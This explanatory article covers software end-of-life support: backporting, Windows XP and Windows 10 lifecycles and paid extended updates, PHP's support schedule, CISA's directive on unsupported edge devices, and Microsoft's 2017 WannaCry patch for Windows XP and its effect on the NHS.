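# End-of-life software support, emergency patches for unsupported systems, and safety fixes for old AI models

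## What software support is and what stops when it ends

Software support is the help and maintenance that a vendor provides for a product after releasing it. The vendor answers customers' questions and fixes bugs and security flaws, which researchers and criminals keep finding for years. The support period is the time during which the vendor commits to issuing fixes for a particular version. It ends on an announced date, called the end of support or end of life. After that date the vendor is no longer committed to fixing anything, though the product may keep working.

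Many people keep using software after its support ends. Vendors have sometimes patched an old product anyway, as Microsoft did for Windows XP during the WannaCry attack of May 2017, and people disagree about whether they should. The same disagreement is starting over AI models, because developers release new versions every few months and some customers stay on the old ones.

### Flaws, patches and backports

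A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend. A fairly typical one came to light in October 2014 in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. Under certain conditions, PHP wrote more data into a block of memory than the block could hold. A remote attacker could use this overflow to crash a PHP application or possibly run code on the server. A patch is a change to released software that removes such a flaw.

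Microsoft has issued patches on a monthly schedule since October 2003. *Inside the MSRC* (2018), Phillip Misner's post for the company's security response centre, explains how staff decide what goes into each month's batch. They grade every reported flaw by severity and give priority to the top two grades, "critical" and "important". Lesser flaws usually wait for the next version of the product, and Microsoft may not fix them in the versions people already have. So a fully supported product can contain known flaws that Microsoft doesn't plan to fix.

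Programmers normally write a fix for the newest code. A backport is that fix adapted to an older version. Red Hat, a company that sells a version of the Linux operating system, does a lot of backporting. Its *Backporting Security Fixes* describes separating the fix from every other change in the new version, checking it for side effects, and applying it to the old version. A Red Hat engineer describes the process in more detail. The engineer sets up a machine with the old version, reproduces the fault there, and finds out which supported versions share it. The engineer then adapts the patch, builds the software, and confirms that the fault is gone. Other programs that depend on the repaired one must also be rebuilt to check that the backport didn't break them. If three versions have the flaw and a fix exists for one, most of this work must be repeated for each of the other two.

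Backporting a fix gets harder as the differences between the two versions grow. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated tools on 1,234 real backports. The best success rate was 85.2% when the old code would accept the patch unchanged, but only 24.0% when the fix had to be restructured. One Linux fix added a field to a data structure that didn't exist in the older target, the core of the phone operating system GrapheneOS. The backport had to pass the same information through a chain of four functions instead, and every tool failed. The only general-purpose coding agent in the study ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results are better evidence of which backports are hard than of what the strongest AI models of late 2026 can do.

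Testing is the other large cost, and it grows with every version a vendor supports. According to old Microsoft figures in Softpedia's *Microsoft's Patch Cooking Process Details Shared with the World*, a single Windows security update went through 500 product tests across the Windows versions then in support, and the company typically also tested it for compatibility with up to 3,000 common applications. Many open-source projects avoid the expense. According to *BackportBench* (2025), a collection of test problems for backporting tools, maintainers often patch only their latest branch, even when older ones still have many users.

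AI is both raising and lowering these costs. In *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), Microsoft told customers to expect more fixes in each release because AI tools now find more flaws in Windows. Microsoft also uses AI to propose fixes and pick the tests that a change is most likely to affect, while people still review the code. It gives no figure for the net effect on costs.

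### Windows XP from sale to last patch

Windows XP went on sale on 25 October 2001. Under Microsoft's Fixed Lifecycle Policy, products like it have two phases of support, mainstream and extended. During mainstream support, customers get security fixes, ordinary bug fixes and some free help from Microsoft's staff, and they can request design changes. Extended support keeps the security fixes, at no additional cost, but drops most of the rest.

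Vendors can lengthen a support period while it is running. Microsoft's mainstream support typically lasted at least five years, or until two years after the next version came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft to support Windows XP Home, MCE until April 2014*. Windows XP's successor, Vista, reached consumers only in January 2007, and XP's mainstream support ran until 14 April 2009. In the week before Vista's launch, Microsoft also announced that XP's home editions would get extended support until 2014, like the professional edition.

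In April 2009, Microsoft limited fixes for ordinary Windows XP bugs to customers with a special contract, as *Key Dates in Windows XP Life Cycle* (Cherry, 2009) explained. It also began charging for most calls for help. Security patches still arrived automatically through Windows Update, the built-in update service (Mackie, 2009, *Windows XP Free Support Ends April 14*), so most users would have noticed little.

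Microsoft patched Windows XP only on recent service packs, the large bundles of accumulated updates that it released every few years. Microsoft's *Windows XP* lifecycle listing gives 13 July 2010 as the end of support for Service Pack 2. Anyone who had not installed Service Pack 3 by then stopped receiving patches almost four years before support for XP itself ended.

That came on 8 April 2014. Ordinary users would get no new security updates after that day, no other fixes, no help from support staff at any price and no new technical articles, as the company had warned in Microsoft's *The Risk of Running Windows XP After Support Ends April 2014* (2013). Its author, Tim Rains, also explained why an unpatched system becomes more dangerous with time:

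1. Microsoft patches a flaw in a newer version, such as Windows 7.
2. Attackers take the patch apart to find the faulty code that it repairs.
3. They check whether XP contains the same fault.
4. If it does, they can build an attack on XP that no later patch will block.

Between July 2012 and July 2013, Microsoft published 45 security bulletins that affected XP, and 30 of them also affected Windows 7 and Windows 8. Microsoft wanted customers to upgrade, so it had reason to stress the danger, but its argument relies on a count of shared flaws and a technique that security researchers also use.

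Microsoft kept writing Windows XP patches after April 2014 but no longer gave them to every user. Paid extended support means security fixes that a vendor sells after the ordinary support period. For XP, Microsoft sold it through custom support agreements negotiated separately with each organisation. According to Microsoft's *Windows XP End of Life & Support Options*, the agreement included critical fixes, important ones cost extra, and the yearly fee doubled in the second year and again in the third. Computerworld reported a limit of three years. According to Mackie (2014), in *Microsoft Slashing Windows XP 'Custom Support' Costs*, the price was about $200 per device with a minimum of 750 devices, so the smallest contract would have come to roughly $150,000. Microsoft had just cut the maximum from an estimated $5 million a year to $250,000.

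The British government bought one more year of Windows XP support, reportedly for $9.2 million, in a deal that also covered old versions of Office and Exchange. The UK Government Technology blog's *Update on the Customer Support Agreement for Windows XP* (2015) pointed out that departments had known for seven years that support would end in 2014. Their technology leaders decided together not to renew the deal.

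For later products, Microsoft replaced these private deals with a standard programme, Extended Security Updates. Microsoft describes it as a "last resort" for customers who are still moving to something newer. It lasts up to three years after the end of extended support and covers only critical flaws or, for some products, important ones as well. Customers who join late must also pay for the time they missed. Microsoft does not count the purchase as extending the product's lifecycle, so a customer can pay for patches to a product that is officially unsupported.

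Windows Embedded POSReady 2009, an edition for cash registers and similar machines, shared XP's code and received patches until 9 April 2019, after the custom agreements for XP had ended. Some owners of ordinary XP computers found that they could get these patches too by changing one setting. Microsoft advised against this, warning of compatibility problems.

### PHP's four years

PHP, a free project led by volunteers, has a much shorter support period than Microsoft, which supported Windows XP for about twelve and a half years. Each PHP branch, meaning a line of releases such as 8.2, gets two years of full support, with regular releases that fix bugs and security flaws. For the next two years, the project fixes only critical security issues and publishes releases only when needed. PHP's *Supported Versions* lists the dates for 8.2, which was first released on 8 December 2022. Its full support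 ended on 31 December 2024, and its security fixes end on 31 December 2026.

Until 2024 the security phase lasted one year. In *Release cycle update*, Zelenka and Rethans (2024) proposed adding a second year, arguing that security releases are infrequent and fairly easy, so users would gain a lot for little work. They excluded updates to certain outside libraries for the Windows version of PHP because these could add significantly more work. Rethans later announced that contributors had voted 31 to 0 in favour.

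The PHP project doesn't sell extended support, but others can because the source code is public. Support for PHP 5.3 ended on 14 August 2014, two months before the overflow flaw described above came to light. The flaw was in every version, but PHP's maintainers fixed it in 5.4 and not in 5.3, whose users were supposed to upgrade. Many of Red Hat's customers could not easily upgrade because programs written for 5.3 might not run on 5.4. Red Hat therefore backported the fix to the copy of PHP 5.3 that it supplied with its operating system. That autumn, one server running PHP 5.3 could have the flaw while another did not. Security scanners that check only version numbers miss this difference and report the repaired copy as vulnerable.

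### Four states that people confuse

When people call a product "discontinued", they may mean any of four things. For Windows XP the four fell years apart.

| State | What it means | When it applied to Windows XP |
|---|---|---|
| No longer sold | The vendor issues no new licences | 30 June 2008 for shops and most PC makers; later for small, cheap laptops |
| No longer supported | The vendor no longer undertakes to issue fixes | 8 April 2014 |
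| No longer patched | No new fixes reach the user | 8 April 2014 for most users, apart from a few emergency patches; later for customers with custom support |
| No longer working | The software stops running | Never; installed copies still start |

Customers confused the end of sales with the end of support as early as 2008. Microsoft was about to stop selling Windows XP, and some bloggers thought support was ending too. Neowin reported that a Microsoft manager had to remind them that support would run until 2014.

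End of support changes nothing in the software itself. On 14 October 2025, the day support for Windows 10 ended, Microsoft released a last round of free patches for it, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A computer that installed them was still as well patched as ever the next day, although it was no longer supported. The danger grows afterwards as people find new flaws, and it grows unevenly because a fix may exist that most users never receive. After support for Windows XP ended in April 2014, Microsoft released a few emergency patches to all XP users, but it normally sent fixes for desktop XP only to organisations with custom agreements, which left most other users running the same code with those flaws unfixed.

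A vendor can also still update software it calls "unsupported", because the word describes only what the vendor has committed to do. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to offer security updates after extended support has ended.

When software runs on the vendor's own servers, the customer has no old copy to keep running. For online services, Microsoft (2020) uses "retirement" to mean the end of both availability and support.

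### Why vendors end support

Vendors most readily cite the work involved as their reason for ending support. When PHP's contributors debated their support schedule, they argued almost entirely about how much time each extra year would take. Red Hat, whose business depends on backporting fixes to older versions, writes that not every operating system maker can manage the workload. Engineers who adapt a fix to a ten-year-old version have less time to work on the current one.

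A patch fixes a flaw in an old system but does not add the protections that engineers built into its successors. Microsoft's lifecycle policy warns that older products may not meet today's security requirements and that the company may be unable to provide security updates for them. Microsoft's main example is XP. Rains called XP's defences state of the art for their time, but reported that attackers had since learned to get around one of them, Data Execution Prevention, which stops the processor from running code in areas of memory meant for data. He also reported that XP computers were infected with malicious software significantly more often than those with newer versions of Windows. In a later post, which eWeek quoted, he wrote of a "tipping point" beyond which dated software can no longer withstand attacks.

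Vendors also earn money from upgrades, a reason for ending support that outside analysts state more openly than vendors do. When Microsoft cut the price of custom support in 2014, it said it wanted large organisations to have temporary cover while they moved to a more modern and secure system. Michael Silver, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechCentral.ie that the agreements were "still priced to encourage companies to migrate". He attributed the price cut to Microsoft's worry that the public might blame it if a large customer's XP machines were infected after the free patches stopped. Revenue cannot be the whole explanation for ending support, because PHP earns nothing when its users upgrade and still ends support after four years.

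## Why people keep running unsupported systems, and who bears the risk

Windows 10 is the largest recent case of people staying on a system after its support ended. In September 2025, a month before the end date, it still ran on just over 40% of Windows desktops, according to Statcounter, which estimates market share from website visits. SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices* (2025) reported that TeamViewer, which makes remote-support software, found Windows 10 on more than 40% of the machines that had recently received help through its product. It also reported that the antivirus company Kaspersky found Windows 10 on 53% of its customers' machines and nearly 60% of those in companies.

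Windows 10's share has fallen since, but only Microsoft knows how far, as TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* pointed out. Statcounter's estimate dropped 9.5 points in February 2026, to 26.27%, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026). Part of that drop is probably noise, since a real fall of that size would mean roughly a hundred million PCs changing system in a month. By August the estimate was back at 30.14%, according to DoNews' *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%* (2026). In October, Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) put Windows 11 on more than 70% of Windows PCs, which leaves a little under 30% for Windows 10 and everything older. Hale's *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (2026) gave a different count of only 16.9% in July. Windows has well over a billion users, so even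 16.9% means more than 150 million computers.

### Windows 11's hardware rules

Microsoft offers Windows 11 as a free upgrade, but only to PCs that meet its hardware requirements. According to Microsoft's *Windows 11 System Requirements*, a PC needs at least 4 GB of memory, 64 GB of storage and a processor on an approved list. It also needs Secure Boot, which stops a PC from starting up with code that no trusted company has signed. Finally, it needs a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), version 2.0, which keeps secrets such as encryption keys in hardware, making them harder for malicious software to reach.

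Owners can sometimes meet these requirements by adding memory or fitting a larger drive, and on some PCs by switching on Secure Boot or the TPM in the settings. Microsoft doesn't consider the processor upgradeable, so a PC with an unsupported one has no official route to Windows 11. In 2021 the company considered supporting Intel's seventh-generation processors, which were in many new PCs in 2017, but accepted only a few.

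Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) defended the requirements on grounds of security and reliability. Secure Boot, for example, can now block the method that the NotPetya attack used to insert its code before Windows started. Microsoft also reported that test machines that did not meet the requirements had 52% more serious crashes than machines that did, which were 99.8% free of crashes. If both figures measure the same thing, the machines that did not meet the requirements were still about 99.7% free of crashes, so the reliability argument is weaker than the security argument.

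In the same post, Microsoft called Windows 10 "the right choice" for people whose PCs couldn't upgrade and who weren't ready to buy a new one, and said in the next sentence that support would end on 14 October 2025. That gave these owners four years' notice, but anyone who had bought a PC in 2017 had done so four years before the rules existed.

Nobody has a good count of the PCs that the rules exclude. Euroconsumers, a group of four European consumer organisations and one in Brazil, found in a survey that 22% of consumers still ran Windows 10 on a computer from 2017 or earlier. Euroconsumers' *Response to Microsoft's Letter* (2025) also repeated an estimate from a technology vendor's blog of more than 850 million excluded devices. That number is almost certainly too high. Windows 10 runs on about 40% of Windows PCs, so even if every one of those failed the rules, there would have to be more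 than two billion Windows PCs in the world to reach it.

### What it costs to stay

Users who stay on Windows 10 can still get security patches by paying for Microsoft's Extended Security Updates programme. For organisations, the price starts at $61 per device and doubles each year, according to Microsoft documentation cited in Neowin's *Microsoft shares updated Windows 10 paid extended support program details*. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) reports that schools pay far less. ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate* lists the earlier prices for Windows 7.

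| Customer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation, Windows 10 | $61 | $122 | $244 | $427 |
| School, Windows 10 | $1 | $2 | $4 | $7 |
| Organisation, Windows 7 | $25 | $50 | $100 | $175 |

A company with 1,000 PCs would pay $61,000 in the first year and $427,000 over all three. Joining late doesn't reduce the bill. The rising price seems to get people to upgrade. In October 2026, as the second-year price was about to apply, Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026) attributed a new wave of upgrades mainly to the cost of staying on Windows 10.

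Microsoft also offered this kind of cover to consumers for the first time, on different terms. They could pay $30 once, redeem 1,000 of the points Microsoft awards for using its services, or turn on Windows Backup, which copies a PC's settings to Microsoft's cloud. One licence covers up to ten PCs. The cover was originally due to end in October 2026.

Euroconsumers objected to these conditions under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest technology platforms. Article 6(6) forbids those platforms from limiting users' ability to switch between applications and services. In its *Letter to Windows* (2025), sent on 29 July, Euroconsumers argued that Microsoft was using essential security patches to steer people towards its own cloud storage and rewards scheme. It also argued that a separate EU law on digital content entitled consumers to free patches for longer. It gave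 Microsoft thirty days to respond and threatened legal action.

In September, Microsoft dropped the backup condition in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so consumers there could get the first year free. Microsoft told reporters that it wanted enrolment to meet "local expectations", while Help Net Security's *European Windows 10 users get an additional year of free security updates* attributed the change to pressure from Euroconsumers. The timing supports that reading. But Euroconsumers had complained to Microsoft rather than to a regulator, so there was no ruling on Euroconsumers' legal argument.

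The European offer still requires users to keep signing in to the PC with a Microsoft account, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*. If they stop, the patches stop within 60 days. Users who don't want to stay signed in can pay the $30 instead.

Euroconsumers welcomed the free year but complained that it was too short. It pointed out that XP users had seven years after Vista's launch before support ended, while Windows 10 users had only four after the launch of Windows 11. In 2026 Microsoft added a second year for consumers everywhere, to 12 October 2027. Club386's *Microsoft is extending Windows 10 security updates for another year* reported that the company wanted to give people more time to move. Consumers who had already enrolled got the extra year automatically, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*, while business terms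 stayed the same. A household can therefore cover ten PCs for two years for $30, while a business pays $183 to cover one, though it can also buy a third year, to October 2028.

### Reasons for staying, and how far each is a choice

Home users can stay on Windows 10 and still receive security patches until October 2027 if they enrol in Microsoft's Extended Security Updates programme. Those who stay without enrolling take a much bigger risk, and their reasons for staying don't always explain why they haven't enrolled.

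A hospital scanner or a factory cutting tool may contain a PC whose software the manufacturer has tested with only one version of Windows. The scanner can work for many years after support for that version ends, but its owner usually can't change the system without the manufacturer's help, and replacing the whole scanner would cost far more than replacing an office PC. The staff who use the scanner have almost no choice. The hospital could have asked before buying it how long the manufacturer would update the software, and it can still keep the scanner off the internet, which removes many routes of attack.

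Other organisations stay because they fear that an upgrade will break something, as Red Hat's customers on PHP 5.3 did. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, told SecurityWeek that some organisations were putting off Windows 11 until they were confident that critical systems would run smoothly. Waiting can be sensible for a while, because a failed upgrade can stop a company's payroll immediately, while a missing patch might never lead to an attack. The case for waiting weakens every month, because more patches are missing and the company has had more time to test.

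Cost matters most to people whose PCs can't run Windows 11, because they need a new computer and some can't afford one. Right to Repair Europe's *Urgent Action Needed to End Software Obsolescence* (2025) argued that people should not have to pay more to keep using laptops they already own. For consumers, cost is a good explanation for keeping Windows 10 but a weaker one for leaving it unpatched, because patches cost $30 at most. It is a better explanation for why a small business would leave its PCs unpatched, because the business can't use the consumer programme and would pay $427 for each PC over three years.

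Some people don't know that support has ended. Their PCs keep working as before, and they may mistake an enrolment notice for an advertisement. It makes little sense to say that they have accepted a risk. Organisations may know the date support ends but not know about all of their machines. Abbott advised companies to combine several sets of records and to scan for home-office PCs and employees' own devices, because no single list was likely to be complete.

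Finally, some people prefer Windows 10. Club386 mentions users who find it less bloated than Windows 11, and TweakTown linked a dip in Windows 11's share to faulty updates and to news that Microsoft would give the FBI customers' disk-encryption recovery keys on request. These users have more choice than anyone else described here, because they can upgrade for free if their PCs meet the hardware requirements, or stay and enrol for extended security updates. Anyone who knows this and does neither is choosing to accept the risk of running an unsupported system.

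### Why the danger grows after support ends

Researchers keep finding flaws in an old system after its support ends. Attackers can use the patches for newer versions to find the same flaws in the old one, as Tim Rains warned Windows XP users in 2013.

Suppose a patch for Windows 11 adds a check that rejects any network message above a certain length. An attacker compares the program before and after the patch, finds the new check, and concludes that the old code accepted messages that were too long. The attacker then sends one to a Windows 10 machine. If the machine crashes, Windows 10 probably has the same flaw, and the attacker can start working out how to use the flaw to take control of the machine. Finding the flaw from scratch might have taken months, but the patch narrows the search to a few changed lines.

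Extended Security Updates make the attacker's work even easier. Microsoft still writes patches for Windows 10 and sends them to every enrolled PC, and an attacker can enrol one too. The attacker can then study the Windows 10 patches directly, instead of guessing whether Windows 10 shares a flaw with Windows 11. PCs outside the programme run the same code without the fix, so each monthly release puts them at slightly more risk while protecting the enrolled PCs.

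The releases are also getting larger. Tarre's *Microsoft patches 622 flaws, including SharePoint bugs* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July 2026, including a record 416 in Windows. Adam Barnett of the security company Rapid7 linked the total to "exploding vulnerability report counts" across the industry. He did not give a cause, though Microsoft's warning about flaws found with AI points to one. This is mostly good news for people with supported systems, since criminals can no longer use the fixed flaws against them, but for people without patches, finding flaws faster only adds to the list of known weaknesses in their systems.

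The count overstates the immediate danger. When Microsoft released the July patches, attackers were already using two of the 622 flaws. Many of the others were in products that a home user doesn't have, and criminals will probably never exploit most of them. The growing list of unfixed flaws matters more, because an attacker needs only one or two that work. In July 2026, nine months after support ended, the average Windows 10 device had about three times as many known flaws as the average Windows 11 device, according to Hale.

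Patches for the programs on an unsupported system slightly slow its loss of security. Microsoft will keep issuing security updates for its Microsoft 365 office programs on Windows 10 until October 2028, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*. These updates can block an attack that depends on a flaw in Word, but they can't fix flaws in Windows 10 itself.

### Harm to the owner and harm to others

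Much of the harm from an unpatched PC falls on its owner. A criminal may lock the owner's files and demand a ransom, or steal a bank password. An owner who knew of the danger and could have avoided it is arguably responsible for the loss.

That case does not cover harm to other people. A worm is malicious software that spreads between machines without any user action. Each PC it infects searches for others with the same flaw, so an owner who skips a patch raises the danger for everyone else who lacks it, including the hospital with the scanner it cannot update and the people who never heard that support had ended.

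Unpatched computers can harm people whose own computers are patched. Criminals assemble hijacked machines into a botnet, a group of computers they control remotely, and use it to send spam or to flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working. The website's owner can't prevent this by installing patches, because the flaws are in other people's computers. The owner of a hijacked PC may notice nothing worse than a slow connection, so they have little reason to fix it.

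The harm can also reach people who depend on a service that fails. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, Britain's National Health Service cancelled appointments for patients who had no say in which software their hospitals ran or how well staff maintained it.

An owner who considers only their own losses will therefore spend too little on security. A consumer might reasonably decide not to spend $30 protecting an old laptop with nothing valuable on it, even though a criminal could use it against others. Directions on Microsoft argued on similar grounds that Microsoft should give everyone the Windows 10 patches free through Windows Update, since this would be best for "everyone's security". The argument is strongest for consumers, because Microsoft has already written the patches and charging for them can only reduce the number of people who install them. It is weaker in the long run, because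 free patches also remove one reason to move to a system with better defences. Under the European offer, the patches are free, but users must still know about the programme and enrol.

### The US order to remove unsupported network devices

The US government went further and took the decision away from some owners. On 5 February 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02. The directive covers "edge devices", the equipment at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet, such as routers and firewalls. It does not cover desktop PCs running Windows 10.

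Edge devices are attractive targets because anyone on the internet can reach them and much of an organisation's traffic passes through them. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet published with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that hackers working for foreign states use unsupported devices as entry points to modern, supported systems. An organisation can therefore patch every PC it owns and still lose its data through one old router. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026), CISA justified its directive partly by the effect of such attacks on Americans' security and privacy.

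Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* sets out what agencies must do. Counted from the date of issue, the deadlines are:

- **At once:** update any device that runs unsupported software to a supported version, if one exists and the update would not disrupt a critical function.
- **By 5 May 2026:** report to CISA every device they own that appears on its list of high-risk unsupported models.
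- **By 5 February 2027:** remove the devices on that list whose support has ended, and extend the inventory to all other unsupported edge devices.
- **By 5 August 2027:** remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified.
- **By 5 February 2028:** have a continuing process that finds devices nearing the end of support and removes them before the date arrives.

In September 2025, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco network devices, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect any that were unsupported by the end of 26 September. The new directive is less harsh because it gives agencies time to plan and buy replacements.

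Federal law requires civilian agencies to comply with CISA's directive, but CISA doesn't fine those that miss a deadline. It tracks their progress with the White House budget office, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Military and intelligence systems are exempt, as is operational technology (computers that control physical equipment), which includes many of the machines that are hardest to update. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, although CISA urges them to.

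CISA warned in the directive that unsupported devices "should not reside anywhere on federal networks", though the order itself is narrower. The directive places all of the work on the agencies that own the equipment, which must find and remove the old devices and pay for new ones. It does not require manufacturers to support devices for longer or to fix those whose support has ended.

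## Microsoft's 2017 WannaCry patch for Windows XP

CISA's directive places no requirements on manufacturers, but a manufacturer can still choose to help users of an old product. On the night of 12 May 2017, while a worm called WannaCry was locking computers in hospitals, companies and government offices around the world, Microsoft released a free security patch for all Windows XP users, three years after support had ended. It is the best-known emergency patch, meaning a fix released to all users of a version whose support has already ended.

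WannaCry spread mainly through Windows 7 machines, whose owners could have installed a free patch two months before the outbreak. Early news reports attributed the spread to old XP machines, which made the XP patch seem too late, but later evidence contradicts most of that account.

### From an NSA tool to a worm

Fortune (2017) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a flaw in Windows and used it to build a hacking tool. The tool, EternalBlue, attacked the first version of Server Message Block (SMB), which Windows computers use to share files over a network. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* traced the flaw to a mistake in converting a 32-bit number into a 16-bit one. A 16-bit number cannot go above 65,535, so a larger size is recorded incorrectly, and data can then overflow the memory set aside for it. An attacker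 could use this overflow to run code on the machine over the network, without its user doing anything.

Thieves stole the tool, EternalBlue. In *Microsoft's Old Software Is Dangerous. Is There a Duty to Fix It?*, Roberts (2017) reports that the NSA warned Microsoft about the theft, which gave the company time to write a patch. Microsoft released the patch, MS17-010, on 14 March 2017 for every version of Windows it still supported, from Vista to Windows 10. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, where any criminal could download it.

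WannaCry appeared four weeks later. It combined EternalBlue with ransomware, a program that encrypts the files on a computer and demands money for the key. On each machine it reached, it worked roughly like this:

1. The program tried to contact a certain web address. If it got an answer, it stopped.
2. If it got no answer, it encrypted the machine's files and demanded about $300 in bitcoin.
3. It also searched the local network and the internet for other machines with the file-sharing flaw and attacked them with EternalBlue. It gave up on a machine after five failed attempts.
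4. Where an attack worked, it used a second NSA tool, a backdoor called DoublePulsar, to load a copy of itself onto the new machine. That copy started again at the first step.

The web address was a kill switch. A researcher known as MalwareTech, who worked for the security company Kryptos Logic, registered it on 12 May to track the worm, without knowing what the address did. New copies of WannaCry then got a response from it and stopped before encrypting anything.

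Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before the kill switch took effect, and reached another two or three million afterwards without locking them. Both estimates depend on guesses about how often people restart their PCs and how many PCs share an internet address. The company's count of about 727,000 affected internet addresses in two weeks is more reliable.

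### What Microsoft announced

In Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks*, Phillip Misner announced the XP patch on 12 May 2017 and called its release a "highly unusual step". The patch also covered Windows Server 2003, whose support had ended in July 2015, and the original Windows 8, whose users were supposed to move to Windows 8.1 by January 2016. Since support ended, only organisations with paid custom support agreements had been able to get security fixes for these three systems.

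Misner said Microsoft made the decision because of the potential impact on customers and their businesses, with the principle of "protecting our customer ecosystem overall" in mind. He did not claim that XP machines were spreading the worm, though many journalists assumed that Microsoft believed they were. Computerworld later admitted making that assumption.

Costin Raiu, who led research at the antivirus company Kaspersky, told Computerworld that Microsoft probably released the patch because it was afraid someone would adapt the NSA's tool to attack XP. *Windows 7 machines most impacted by WannaCrypt*, a Reuters report in iTnews, suggested that Microsoft wanted to head off criticism of the fees it charged for old systems. The company may have had both motives. Misner's post partly supports Raiu's explanation, because it warned that this type of attack might evolve.

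### A fix that had existed since February

Microsoft had already written the XP patch by 12 May. The Register examined the files and found that Microsoft had built and digitally signed them on 11 and 13 February, in the same week as the patches for supported versions. A digital signature shows who issued a file and stops matching if anyone changes the file afterwards, so the patch that XP users received in May was the one Microsoft had finished in February.

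Customers with custom support apparently received the patch long before everyone else. The Register inferred this from the dates and the terms of custom support, and Reuters reported that Microsoft had previously offered the patch only to paying customers.

Microsoft probably withheld the fix from XP users without a contract for two months rather than three. It postponed its whole February patch release to March, as Trend Micro's *Exploits & Vulnerabilities* noted, so users of supported versions also waited until 14 March. From that day, Windows 7 users could install the fix for free, but XP users could get it only with a contract.

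The dates embarrassed Microsoft because its president, Brad Smith, had just criticised the NSA for hoarding software flaws. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published on 14 May, Smith compared the theft of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. The Register replied that Microsoft had been stockpiling patches.

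The comparison between Microsoft and the NSA is only partly fair. The NSA kept the flaw secret from the one company that could fix it, which left every Windows user exposed. Microsoft told the public about the flaw in March and fixed it for most users. But someone with an XP machine and no support contract was in much the same position as before, with a flaw that other people knew about and no way to remove it.

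The Financial Times then reported that Microsoft had held back a free update that could have slowed WannaCry. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that custom support was a "stopgap measure" and that the company would prefer customers to upgrade, according to an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017). The story also said, incorrectly, that the March patch was free only to Windows 10 users, which suggests that Windows 7 users had no free protection. Whether Microsoft was wrong to withhold the XP fix depends on what a vendor owes after support ends, but the evidence on how the worm spread can settle whether an earlier release would have slowed it.

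### What the fix cost before 12 May

Sources agree that custom support for Windows XP cost $200 per device in the first year after regular support ended and $400 in the second, but they differ on the third. The Register gave a price of $800. The Financial Times gave $1,000, according to Millennium Post's *Microsoft's free custom support could have stopped 'WannaCrypt'* (2017).

| Year after support ended | Reported price per device |
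|---|---|
| First, from April 2014 | $200 |
| Second, from April 2015 | $400 |
| Third, from April 2016 | $800 or $1,000 |

The lower figure fits better with other evidence about the contracts. Microsoft's terms doubled the fee each year, which gives $800. Bekker (2015), in *Bekker's Blog*, reported a similar pattern in the US Navy's contract. The Navy was paying $9.1 million for a year of custom support because it could not take the networks on ships at sea out of service for long, and a third year would roughly double the cost. The Financial Times may have been describing a different contract, since Microsoft negotiated each one separately.

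Large customers could pay much less than the list price. eWeek's *IRS Pays Microsoft for Extended XP Support* reported that the US tax agency paid under $500,000 to cover 58,000 computers, or less than $9 each. A small business with ten XP machines could not have bought the fix in March for $200 or $1,000 a machine, because the smallest contract covered 750 devices.

The fee covered a year of fixes, so a customer who paid it got the WannaCry patch along with all the others Microsoft wrote for XP that year. Some reports wrongly described the fee as the price of the WannaCry patch.

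### The damage to the National Health Service

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) became the best-known victim, though the attackers had not singled it out. In England, local organisations called trusts run its hospitals and many other services. The first trusts reported problems late on the morning of 12 May, and by 4 p.m. NHS England had declared a major incident.

The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts. The worm infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 were not counted as infected but reported disruption, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices, the local surgeries where most patients first see a doctor.

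Staff went back to pen and paper, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated the total at 19,494 by adding the usual number of follow-up visits, but never checked the actual figure. At least 139 patients whose appointments were cancelled had urgent referrals for possible cancer. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and none paid the ransom, as far as the auditors could establish. The auditors found no official figure for the cost of the disruption. ITPro's *What is WannaCry?* gives a later estimate of about £92 million.

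The trusts had plenty of warning about XP. In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office wrote to them offering help with security for old equipment until April 2015, and told them it was essential to have "robust plans" to leave XP by then. That help ended with the government's custom support agreement. According to The Register, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, ended the agreement to save money, but the government's technology blog described a joint decision by departments' technology leaders.

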